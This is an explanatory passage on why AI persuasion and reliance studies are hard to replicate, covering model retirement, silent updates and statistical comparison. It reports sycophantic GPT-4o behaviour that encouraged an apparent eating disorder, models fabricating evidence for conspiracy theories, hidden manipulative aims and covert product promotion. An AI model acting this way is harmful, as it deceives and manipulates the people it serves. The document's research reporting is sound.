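Large replication projects include studies much older than any of this allows for. Some of the papers that Tyner and colleagues tested were more than a decade old. If a similar project in the 2030s tries to replicate the persuasion experiments of 2025, every closed model used in those experiments will almost certainly have been retired.

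### Open models on somebody else's computer

Researchers who rent access to open-weight models instead of running them themselves can also lose access when a service withdraws the models. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used open models through a single commercial service and took his measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he checked again on 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models he had named, three on 16 June and seven on 15 July.

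His study tested whether models give the same answer when asked repeatedly to work out the structure of a set of instructions. It had no human participants. Four of the eight models in his main ranking were no longer available, including the one in second place.

Only the hosting ended, so researchers may still be able to run the models themselves, depending on the models' size. Among the withdrawn models, many research groups could run Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), but not a DeepSeek model with 671 billion. Even a successful rerun would not quite repeat the original, because Sarkar requested the models by name and could not verify whether the service ran the original weights or altered versions.

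Sarkar also recalls an earlier case, which Johnson and Obradovich reported in 2024. They could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003. Other researchers could inspect their data and code but could not produce new data in the same way.

### What the providers keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses heavily in-house from then on. One of its several reasons is that retiring models restricts research on them, especially comparisons with newer ones. Another, which it calls the most speculative, is that the models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

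Preserving a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model available to the public. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date.

The commitment keeps exact replication possible, but only for the company. It covers only the weights and a record of interviews with the model before retirement. Repeating a study of the Claude app would also require the system prompt and filters used at the time, which the commitment doesn't mention.

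Outside researchers can use one retired Claude model, Claude Opus 3. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that it remains available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic intends to approve API requests liberally. The company chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting, and it makes no commitment to do the same for later models.

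A team that ran a persuasion experiment on Opus 3 in 2024 could therefore apply to repeat it, or to compare Opus 3 directly with a current Claude model by assigning half the participants to each. For models without such an arrangement, a researcher has to negotiate with the company, which may be reluctant to help test whether its old product manipulated people.

### Retirement as an event in people's lives

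In most persuasion experiments, the model's retirement makes no difference to participants, who talked to it for a few minutes and may not know its name. In a long study of reliance, participants may have grown attached to the model, and its retirement can then affect what the researchers are measuring.

GPT-4o is the best-documented example. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. On 29 January 2026 the company announced a second withdrawal, which took effect on 13 February. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages in the months around these events.

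About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Of those, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited the way GPT-4o responded, and 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Very few posts were mainly about finding an alternative. People who used the hashtag had already decided to campaign for GPT-4o, so these figures don't measure how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users in general. They do show that some people didn't see a newer model as a substitute, however capable it was.

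(The study has a replication problem of its own. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and OpenAI will shut that model down on 14 January 2027.)

If a 28-day trial like Fang's had started on 25 January, the February withdrawal would have interrupted it. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, so participants would have learned in the first week that they were about to lose the model and would have lost it in the third. By the final survey, some of the distress that the trial counts towards emotional dependence could have come from actually losing the model.

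Random assignment would only partly protect a study if its model were retired before the study ended. If every group used GPT-4o, every group would lose it, but the groups that had become more attached might react more strongly, and their most upset members might drop out. If the control group had no chatbot, the loss would affect only the treated participants, and the difference between the groups would combine the effect of using a chatbot with the effect of losing it.

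Researchers could also use a withdrawal to check their measures of dependence. People who answer a survey question about how much they would miss a chatbot are predicting their own feelings. A team that has measured dependence before an announced shutdown can see whether people with high scores struggle afterwards, or whether they switch to the new model and forget the old one. GPT-4o was retired with two weeks' notice, so only a team that already had participants enrolled could have tried this.

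## When the model changes under the same name

Researchers usually know when a provider retires a model because their requests fail, but they may not notice if the provider changes the model and keeps the name. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training, but OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o.

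### Four kinds of change

A provider can point an alias to a new snapshot. On 13 January 2026, for example, OpenAI moved gpt-realtime-mini, a model for voice conversations, to a December 2025 snapshot. Developers could still get the October 2025 snapshot by requesting its full name, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to the API. Other aliases move often, such as chat-latest, which follows the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released or updated it on six dates between 5 May and 24 November 2026. In June the alias stood for ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model, but by August it stood for the latest model available to paying subscribers.

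A provider can also train a model further and put the new version in place of the old one. If the old version has no name of its own, nobody can request it, which makes this worse for a replicator than a moved alias. Dated snapshots are supposed to prevent this, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that they know of no provider that offers exact versions, lasting access and assurances that both can be trusted. A model can also change under the same name because of a repair. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models processed images, kept their names, and advised developers to rerun any tests that used images. The repair would matter to an experiment in which participants upload photographs, but probably not to one that uses only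 text.

The provider can also change its system prompt or safety filters without changing the weights, and these changes can affect API users too. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent. The monitoring can stop a conversation for review.

Finally, a provider can route some requests to another model. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback in ChatGPT for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. In a study of reliance, the heaviest users would be the most likely to get the smaller model. If they trusted the chatbot less as a result, heavy use might appear to protect people from dependence. API users choose the model themselves, so their main risk is that the provider redirects requests for a retired model, as in Google's case.

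The table shows which changes can reach a study.

| Change | API, dated snapshot | API, alias | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name points to a new snapshot | No | Yes | Yes |
| The provider trains the model further | Not if the provider keeps its word | Yes | Yes |
| The provider changes its instructions or filters | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| The provider routes requests to another model | Mainly after retirement | Mainly after retirement | Yes |

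In an app, all four changes can happen during the same study without the researchers knowing. Michaelov and colleagues add that ChatGPT's updates do not always reach everyone at once, so two participants may talk to different models on the same day.

### An early dispute about GPT-4

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. GPT-4 was much worse at recognising primes in June. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, code from both models also became less likely to run, but both improved slightly on the puzzles. GPT-3.5 gave helpful answers to 2% of the sensitive questions in March and 8% in June, while GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

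Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour does not show a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper, happens regularly and changes what the model does with those capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get zero, though neither could tell the difference. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The coding result was also doubtful, because the June version had begun to add other text to its code and the test counted that as a failure.

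The objection is sound, but it offers little reassurance for persuasion experiments, because they measure the effect of a model's behaviour. Participants respond only to the arguments the model makes, even if it could have made better ones under other instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that changed behaviour can break software built on a model that has lost no capabilities.

Their point about the prime numbers applies to persuasion too. If every participant in an experiment holds a false belief, a model that has started contradicting everyone will seem to have become better at correcting mistakes.

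### Two versions of GPT-4o

The best evidence that such changes affect persuasion comes from three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in Britain, some of whom took part in more than one study. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose a political proposal, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if living costs rise. A model then tried to persuade the participant to support it, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants answered the same three questions about the proposal, on 0–100 scales, before and after the conversation. In the third study, the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from home.

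The third study ran from 17 April to 9 May 2025 and had 19,812 participants. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to GPT-4.5 or to one of two versions of GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. The August version moved opinion by 8.62 percentage points compared with the control group. The March version moved it by 11.76 points, about 36% more.

Those figures are for the models as OpenAI supplied them. In half of the conversations, the researchers added a second model that chose the most persuasive of 20 possible replies. When they included these conversations and compared the two versions directly, the March version was 3.50 points ahead (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.09).

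The March version was also less accurate, with the share of accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84).

People from the same pool were randomly assigned to talk to one version or the other. Both groups took part during the same three weeks, with the same issues and instructions, so the version caused the difference between them.

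Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to post-training, the training a base model gets after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI shows the base model examples of good replies, then has the model write its own replies and adjusts it towards those that score well. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training, and OpenAI describes its GPT-4o updates in similar terms. But outsiders can't check that the base model was identical, or that OpenAI added no hidden instructions to one version, so although the experiment shows that the version mattered, the explanation relies partly on what OpenAI has said about its models.

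The difference is large by the study's own standards, since the researchers estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add 3.19 points. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, also highlights this comparison in *How do AI models persuade?*.

Results for the August version make it less likely that the gap reflects general instability in such experiments. That version moved opinion by 8.43 points in the first study, 8.45 in the second and 8.62 in the third. The effect barely changed between December 2024 and May 2025, even though the studies differed somewhat in design.

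### What a replicator would have concluded

If one team had published the 8.62-point result and named its model only as "GPT-4o", another team trying to replicate it in April 2025 could easily have used the newer version. *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the alias gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, while chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the newer model from ChatGPT. Two teams could have used different models in the same week and both truthfully written "GPT-4o" in their methods sections.

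With the newer version, the second team would have found an effect of nearly 12 points. Both measurements would have been right, but the second team might have decided that its participants were easier to persuade or that the original team had made a mistake. If the studies had come in the other order, the effect would have fallen by about a quarter, and the first result would have looked exaggerated.

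A team that doesn't know it is using a newer model won't consider the model as a possible explanation when its results differ from the original study's.

A smaller study might not have detected a difference. The standard error in Costello and colleagues' first study was about 1.5 points. If two studies were that precise, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.1 points, so a 3.1-point difference would usually be attributed to chance. The second team would then report a successful replication. Unless it fact-checked the conversations, it would not learn that its model made false claims more often.

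OpenAI's announcement of the March update would not have helped much. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. In it, OpenAI promised better handling of detailed instructions and technical problems, improved intuition and creativity, and fewer emojis, but did not mention persuasion or accuracy. OpenAI confirmed in another tweet that chatgpt-4o-latest had changed too, though its API changelog has no entry for the update. Willison considered the alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

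### The same model with different instructions

Changing the instructions can have nearly as large an effect as changing the version. Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade the user without revealing this goal, then randomly added one of eight further instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The "information" instruction was to act as a canvasser who leads with evidence and focuses on facts the user probably doesn't know.

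Averaged across the studies, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt. Some instructions, including one to draw out and reflect on the user's views before offering any arguments, made the models less persuasive than the basic prompt did.

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o also depended on the prompt. With the information prompt, the March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Its persuasive advantage over the August version was largest with that prompt, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A team that copied the original prompt word for word could therefore have widened the gap between versions.

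Hackenburg and colleagues wrote and published these instructions. Providers add their own in consumer apps, and most keep them secret. According to Michaelov and colleagues, Claude is one of the few closed models whose provider publishes any part of the system prompt. With most other chat products, researchers can't report the full instructions because they have never seen them.

A hidden prompt is a confound, something that varies along with what the researchers want to compare, so that either could explain the result. If people become more dependent on one company's chatbot than on another's, the cause might be the model or the instructions added to it. A randomised experiment within a single app is safer if all the groups get the same hidden prompt. The difference between the groups is then a real effect of the product as it was at the time. But the prompt becomes a confound again when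 another team repeats the experiment a year later, after the provider has rewritten it.

For example, a provider might add an instruction asking for shorter replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. If the claims cause the persuasion, an instruction that led to ten fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 3 points, even with the same weights.

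Providers do change these prompts without telling users first. Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI altered ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage from a bad update. Its account of 2 May explains the purpose of the change but doesn't give the wording, so researchers who had a study running in the app that night couldn't tell from it what instructions ChatGPT had been given.

### The April 2025 update

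OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

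OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The company had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. An announcement would probably not have warned researchers about the increased sycophancy, the change that mattered most to them, because OpenAI hadn't noticed it.

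On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, users of GPT-4o had gone from the old model to a new one, then to the new one with different instructions, and then back to the old one, all under the same name.

If a 28-day trial like Fang and colleagues' had started on Monday 7 April, its participants would have received the update on days 18 and 19, the new instructions on the night of day 21, and the old model again on days 22 and 23. A weekly survey on day 21 would have measured their emotional dependence while they were using the sycophantic version.

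Four days of the sycophantic version could change the result of a 28-day study. If, to use invented rates, dependence normally grew by one unit a day and the sycophantic version tripled that rate, participants would gain 36 units over the month instead of 28. A replication with a stable model would then find a smaller effect, and comparing the two teams' procedures would not reveal why. The effect of those four days might, however, have faded by the final survey.

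As with a withdrawal, random assignment would only partly protect the trial, because the update might not have affected all the groups equally. A chatbot that reinforces negative emotions probably changes a conversation about a divorce more than one about recipes. The trial might have found that personal conversations increase dependence even if much of the difference came from a few unusual days. The update could also have strengthened the link between heavy use and dependence, if people talked longer to a chatbot that flattered them.

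In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes how a user can come to trust a model's behaviour, which then changes without the user knowing. He was talking about software, but the same could happen in a reliance experiment. By the third week, participants might have learned when ChatGPT's advice was worth following, then applied that lesson to a model more inclined to agree with them.

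A brief persuasion experiment is less likely to span a model update, but recruitment can take weeks. If 60% of participants had talked to the August version of GPT-4o and 40% to the March version, the average effect would have been about 9.9 points, which is wrong for both versions. The comparison with a control group would still be fair if the researchers ran both groups at the same time. If they tested one model in early April and another in late April, they could mistake the effect of an update for a difference between models.

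Hackenburg and colleagues' third study was under way during the April update. If the researchers used chatgpt-4o-latest for the March version, and the update also reached that alias, some of the study's conversations were with the sycophantic model. This may not have happened, because OpenAI's account of the update covers only ChatGPT. Even if it did, it could hardly explain the whole 3.50-point lead. The sycophantic version was in use for about five of the study's 23 days, so it would have had to be around 16 points more persuasive than the August version to produce that lead on its own.

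Researchers running month-long studies in consumer apps should expect a model update. If GPT-4o's five major updates had been evenly spaced over its first year, a 28-day study would have had about a 40% chance of including one. The 2026 update dates for chat-latest suggest that the risk is now higher. A 28-day study that began on a random day between 5 May and 24 November would have had about a two-in-three chance of including an update to that alias.

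Researchers can reduce the damage from a mid-study update by starting participants on different dates. If everyone begins on 7 April and the model is updated in their third week, nobody can separate the effect of the update from the effect of the third week of use. If some people begin in March and others in late April, the researchers can compare people in their third week with and without the update.

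## Repeating a study with a newer model

When the original model has been retired or changed, researchers usually have to use a different model to check an old result. Several teams have done this with the 2024 conspiracy experiment, in which a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.8 points in one study and 12.3 in another, compared with controls.

### The conspiracy dialogues with other models

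Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. To test whether the conversations work only because people know they are talking to a machine, they told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Of the 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

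Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. The study had no untreated control group, so the fairest comparison is with the raw fall of about 18 points in the treatment group of the first 2024 study. The 10-point fall is a little over half that size, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo, because Boissin's participants also had two rounds of conversation instead of three.

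Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, switched to a different company's model. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against the one each person believed most. A control group talked to Claude about working from home. A third group did the same, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory. The message contained no counter-arguments, so the researchers could test whether people lower their belief ratings just because they can tell what the researchers want.

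Claude's arguments lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points compared with the message. Rabb and colleagues conclude that the effect is not specific to one model. The result is good evidence that a different model can produce the effect, but the team changed both the model and the topic. If Claude were more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo and antisemitic beliefs were harder to shift, the two differences could have cancelled out.

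The effect may also have faded faster than in the 2024 study, which found no significant fading over two months. When Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of their participants again after about five weeks, they estimated that 49% of the immediate effect remained. They attribute most of the loss to belief drifting down in the control group. Among people who had talked to Claude about their theory, average belief was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up.

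Boissin and colleagues attribute the effect to the facts and evidence in the conversation, which any capable model could supply, so the effect should survive a change of model. This fits research on written messages of about 200 words, summarised by Bocconi University, which found that once a model can write a clear and relevant argument of that length, making it bigger adds little persuasion. Models probably differ more in conversations, since two versions of GPT-4o alone were about three points apart.

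### Could 115 people have revealed a difference?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, report what looks like a much closer match. They had 1,035 people in the US and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the person more dependent on AI) or beneficial. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then repeated the study on 115 new people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mean shift was 15.8 points with Gemini and 15.7 with GPT-4o, which the researchers take as evidence that their findings generalise across models.

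The match is much weaker than it looks because these are absolute shifts, which ignore direction. If half the participants moved up 16 points and the other half moved down 16, the mean absolute shift would be 16 even though the model had produced no net shift. People who set a slider slightly differently the second time, without changing their minds, also add to the figure.

Shen and colleagues also give standardised effects (0.148 for GPT-4o and 0.167 for Gemini) and standard deviations (22.4 and 21.0). If the standardised effects are the average change divided by its standard deviation, as they appear to be, the net shifts were only about 3.3 and 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between them is

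√(22.4²/1,035 + 21.0²/115) ≈ 2.1 points.

The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about −4 to +4. If Gemini had no net effect, or an effect more than twice GPT-4o's, the study would probably not have detected the difference. The difference would have had to be nearly 6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even that calculation pools all six conditions, so it doesn't test the more interesting question of whether a harmful hidden aim moves people in the harmful direction. With GPT-4o, such an aim roughly doubled the odds. With Gemini, each condition had about 19 people, so a comparison between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The repetition rules out a drastic change in how much people's ratings shift, but it can't show that the two models are equally manipulative.

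### A model that wouldn't promote conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues adapted the conspiracy experiment to test whether AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for or against it. Everyone who heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims, which on average left them believing the theory less than they had at the start.

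The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The results were similar. Standard GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when told to argue for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when told to argue against it.

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, each with its normal safeguards. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker rated its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

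| Model | Change in belief (95% interval) | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and declined outright in another 15.6%. (The Gemini figure covers two models, because Google upgraded the service to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the study was running.)

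A team that repeated the GPT-4o experiment with only GPT-5.2 would have found that belief fell by 14 points, whereas the original found a rise of 12. The team might have concluded that the first result was a fluke or that the public had become harder to persuade. Results from the other three models show that both conclusions would be wrong, because people from the same pool, in the same weeks, believed more in a conspiracy theory after one of those models argued for it.

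Refusal is different from weak persuasion because it changes whether participants get the treatment at all. If a model makes the assigned argument in a share *p* of conversations, and belief changes by *e*₁ on average in those and by *e*₀ in the rest, the average effect is

*p* × *e*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *e*₀.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the average rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. The model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points when it did. An overall average of 4.6 implies that belief rose by about 8 points in the other conversations. So roughly 4 points of the shrinkage came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed.

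When the result is split like this, comparing only the conversations where each model complied can mislead. A model may refuse more often for the wilder theories or the more doubtful participants, and the remaining conversations are then no longer a random sample. Researchers should report the average over everyone they assigned, along with how often the model complied.

GPT-5.2's −14.0 is the right figure for what happens when people misuse a product as its company supplies it, because refusals are part of that outcome. It is weak evidence about whether people can resist false arguments, because GPT-5.2 so often refused to make them. Refusals probably affect research on harmful persuasion much more than research on ordinary politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told seven models to argue about the minimum wage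 and university fees for illegal immigrants, and recorded no refusals in their first experiment and one in their second.

### Newer models and social pressure

Models have also changed in how readily they give in to users, which matters for studies of sycophancy and reliance. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 38 models on the same four-turn scenarios. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note or wants praise for quitting a job to day-trade. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

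In a second test, Parikh asked 45 models to judge choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked each question neutrally and then with "right?" on the end, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Adding "right?" made early GPT models agree 4 percentage points more often, but it made the latest ones agree 28 points less often. For Claude models, the effect went from +7 points to −32.

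Suppose a 2023 study found that people became overconfident after a chatbot endorsed their mistakes. A team repeating it with a current model might find much less overconfidence because the model endorses fewer mistakes, even if people respond to an endorsement exactly as they did before. To distinguish a change in the model's behavior from a change in people's responses, the team would need to count how often the model agreed with a wrong answer, or show participants fixed replies that agree with their wrong answers.

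The old findings on sycophancy are still useful because the problem isn't solved. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. ("Maybe?" also weakens the claim, so the claim may deserve more agreement.) A replication could get opposite results from the same model depending on how confident its participants sound. The trend is also observational, since newer models differ from older ones in size and training as well as date. Parikh also had to test the older models as their providers serve them now, and they may have behaved differently when people first used them.

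None of these tests involved human participants, so they show how the treatment has changed but not how much people's reliance has changed with it.

### What else could explain a mismatch

An old study and its repetition differ in more than the model. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran much the same test of labels as Boissin's team, but with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. A chatbot labelled as an AI lowered belief by 7.9 points compared with controls, while a chatbot that participants thought was human lowered it by 13.8. Boissin and colleagues had found no difference between labels. Their data were about 518,000 times more probable under a statistical model without effects of label or tone than under one with them (a ratio called the Bayes factor).

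Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would work better. They suggest two reasons for the mismatch. Health is more personal, so people may care more about who is advising them, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots by the time of their study. Ballot's team also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, whereas Boissin's main analysis kept the doubters. This difference is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because Boissin's result stayed the same when the doubters were excluded. The two studies don't show whether topic or period was responsible, but a very strong null result in one setting did not hold in the other.

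The participants may have changed too, even if a team recruits them the same way. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four 2026 experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. If use and trust both keep growing, their effects could offset each other.

A recruitment panel can also supply a different mix of people from the same population. Costello's team recruited all four samples through one marketplace, yet the average age was 59 in the first two experiments and 48 in the third. The age gap probably made little difference here, since age had no reliable association with how much people changed their minds, but a replicator who hadn't measured age wouldn't know that.

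The procedure can also change even when the questionnaire stays the same. In the fourth experiment, the newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for standard GPT-4o, and participants spent nearly ten minutes talking to them instead of under six. If the newer models persuade more, it may be because they write more. Researchers could treat this as a difference between the models or as a fault in the comparison, depending on what they wanted to hold fixed.

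A study can sometimes show directly that the model is responsible for a different result. Chen and colleagues gave newer models the "information" instruction, which tells the model to lead with facts and had worked best in Hackenburg's British experiments. Across 19,145 participants, it brought no overall gain. The models, countries and issues all differed from the original, so any of them could have been the reason. But the team had randomly assigned both the model and the instruction, and the instruction's effect varied by model. GPT-5 won over 20.4% of people with the plain instruction and 11.0% with the information instruction. In an earlier round, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 17.1% to 12.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each gained about 3 points.

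The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their uncertainty, so they may be noise. The drop for OpenAI's models appeared in two separate samples with different models, so chance is a poor explanation. The drop also shows that findings about why persuasion works can depend on the model as much as findings about how strongly it works.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

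Chance has to be considered when results match as well as when they differ, because a study can easily miss a real difference.

Rabb's effect was 13.1 points, and the first 2024 study's was 16.8. The difference is 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.0, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 7.6. The interval just includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But the results are also compatible with an effect 7 points smaller with Claude and antisemitic theories.

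An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the old and new effects differ, rather than that they are the same. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to see whether they can reject the possibility that the new effect is smaller than the old one by at least the margin, and the other to see whether they can reject the possibility that it is larger by at least the margin. If they can reject both, they may call the effects equivalent within that margin. With the usual 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

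The 90% interval for the difference between the effects in Rabb's study and the original runs from about 0.4 to 7.0 points. With a margin of 5 points, the two effects fail the equivalence test, but they also don't differ significantly, so the comparison is inconclusive.

In their 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues point out how readers can get equivalence bounds from the confidence intervals. In the first experiment, the rise in belief from promoting a theory and the fall from arguing against it differed in size by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0. The end of the interval farther from zero is 4.0, so the data rule out a difference of more than about 4 points in either direction, which is much more useful to know than that the difference was "not significant".

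No formula can set the margin, so researchers have to use judgement. A margin of 5 points is strict for an effect of 17 points but too wide for an effect of 3 points, because a model with no effect would count as equivalent. The Gemini repetition would have had this problem.

Retirement makes equivalence harder to show because nobody can add participants to the original study, so its standard error stays at 1.5 points. Even if a successor model had exactly the same effect, and a team tested it on so many people that the new estimate had no error, the team would have only about a 27% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. Researchers who expect their model to be retired therefore have a reason to run a larger study than they need for their own purposes.

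### Testing several models at once

A team that tests one new model and gets a different result has to consider every explanation above. If it randomly assigns people among four new models, the participants, period and panel are the same for all four, so a failure to replicate with only one probably reflects something about that model. Costello and colleagues could attribute the missing effect to GPT-5.2 for this reason. A result that holds with all four also supports a broader claim than a study of one model could.

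Dividing people among models leaves fewer people per model, though, which makes differences between models harder to detect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five chatbots. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbots to push those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of search engine users. They call the effects consistent across the five models because no two differed significantly.

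That is good evidence that the overall effect doesn't depend on one model, but it doesn't show that the models are equally persuasive. With five conditions and five models, each combination had about 80 people. Two groups of that size have to differ by around 15 percentage points for the difference to be significant, even without the correction for multiple comparisons that Salvi and colleagues rightly applied.

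Chen and colleagues had bigger groups and found a fairly stable ranking of models by persuasiveness. Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both experiments, Grok 4 was generally the least, and the GPT and Gemini models fell in between. In the second experiment, effects on views of the minimum wage ranged from 10.7 percentage points for Grok 4 to 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model persuaded people, but the choice of model could change the size of the measured effect by about half.

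Meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, should be able to estimate how much effects vary between models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies that compared AI persuasion with human persuasion, with 12 effects and 17,422 participants. On average, AI and humans were equally persuasive. But about 76% of the variation between the effects came from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error.

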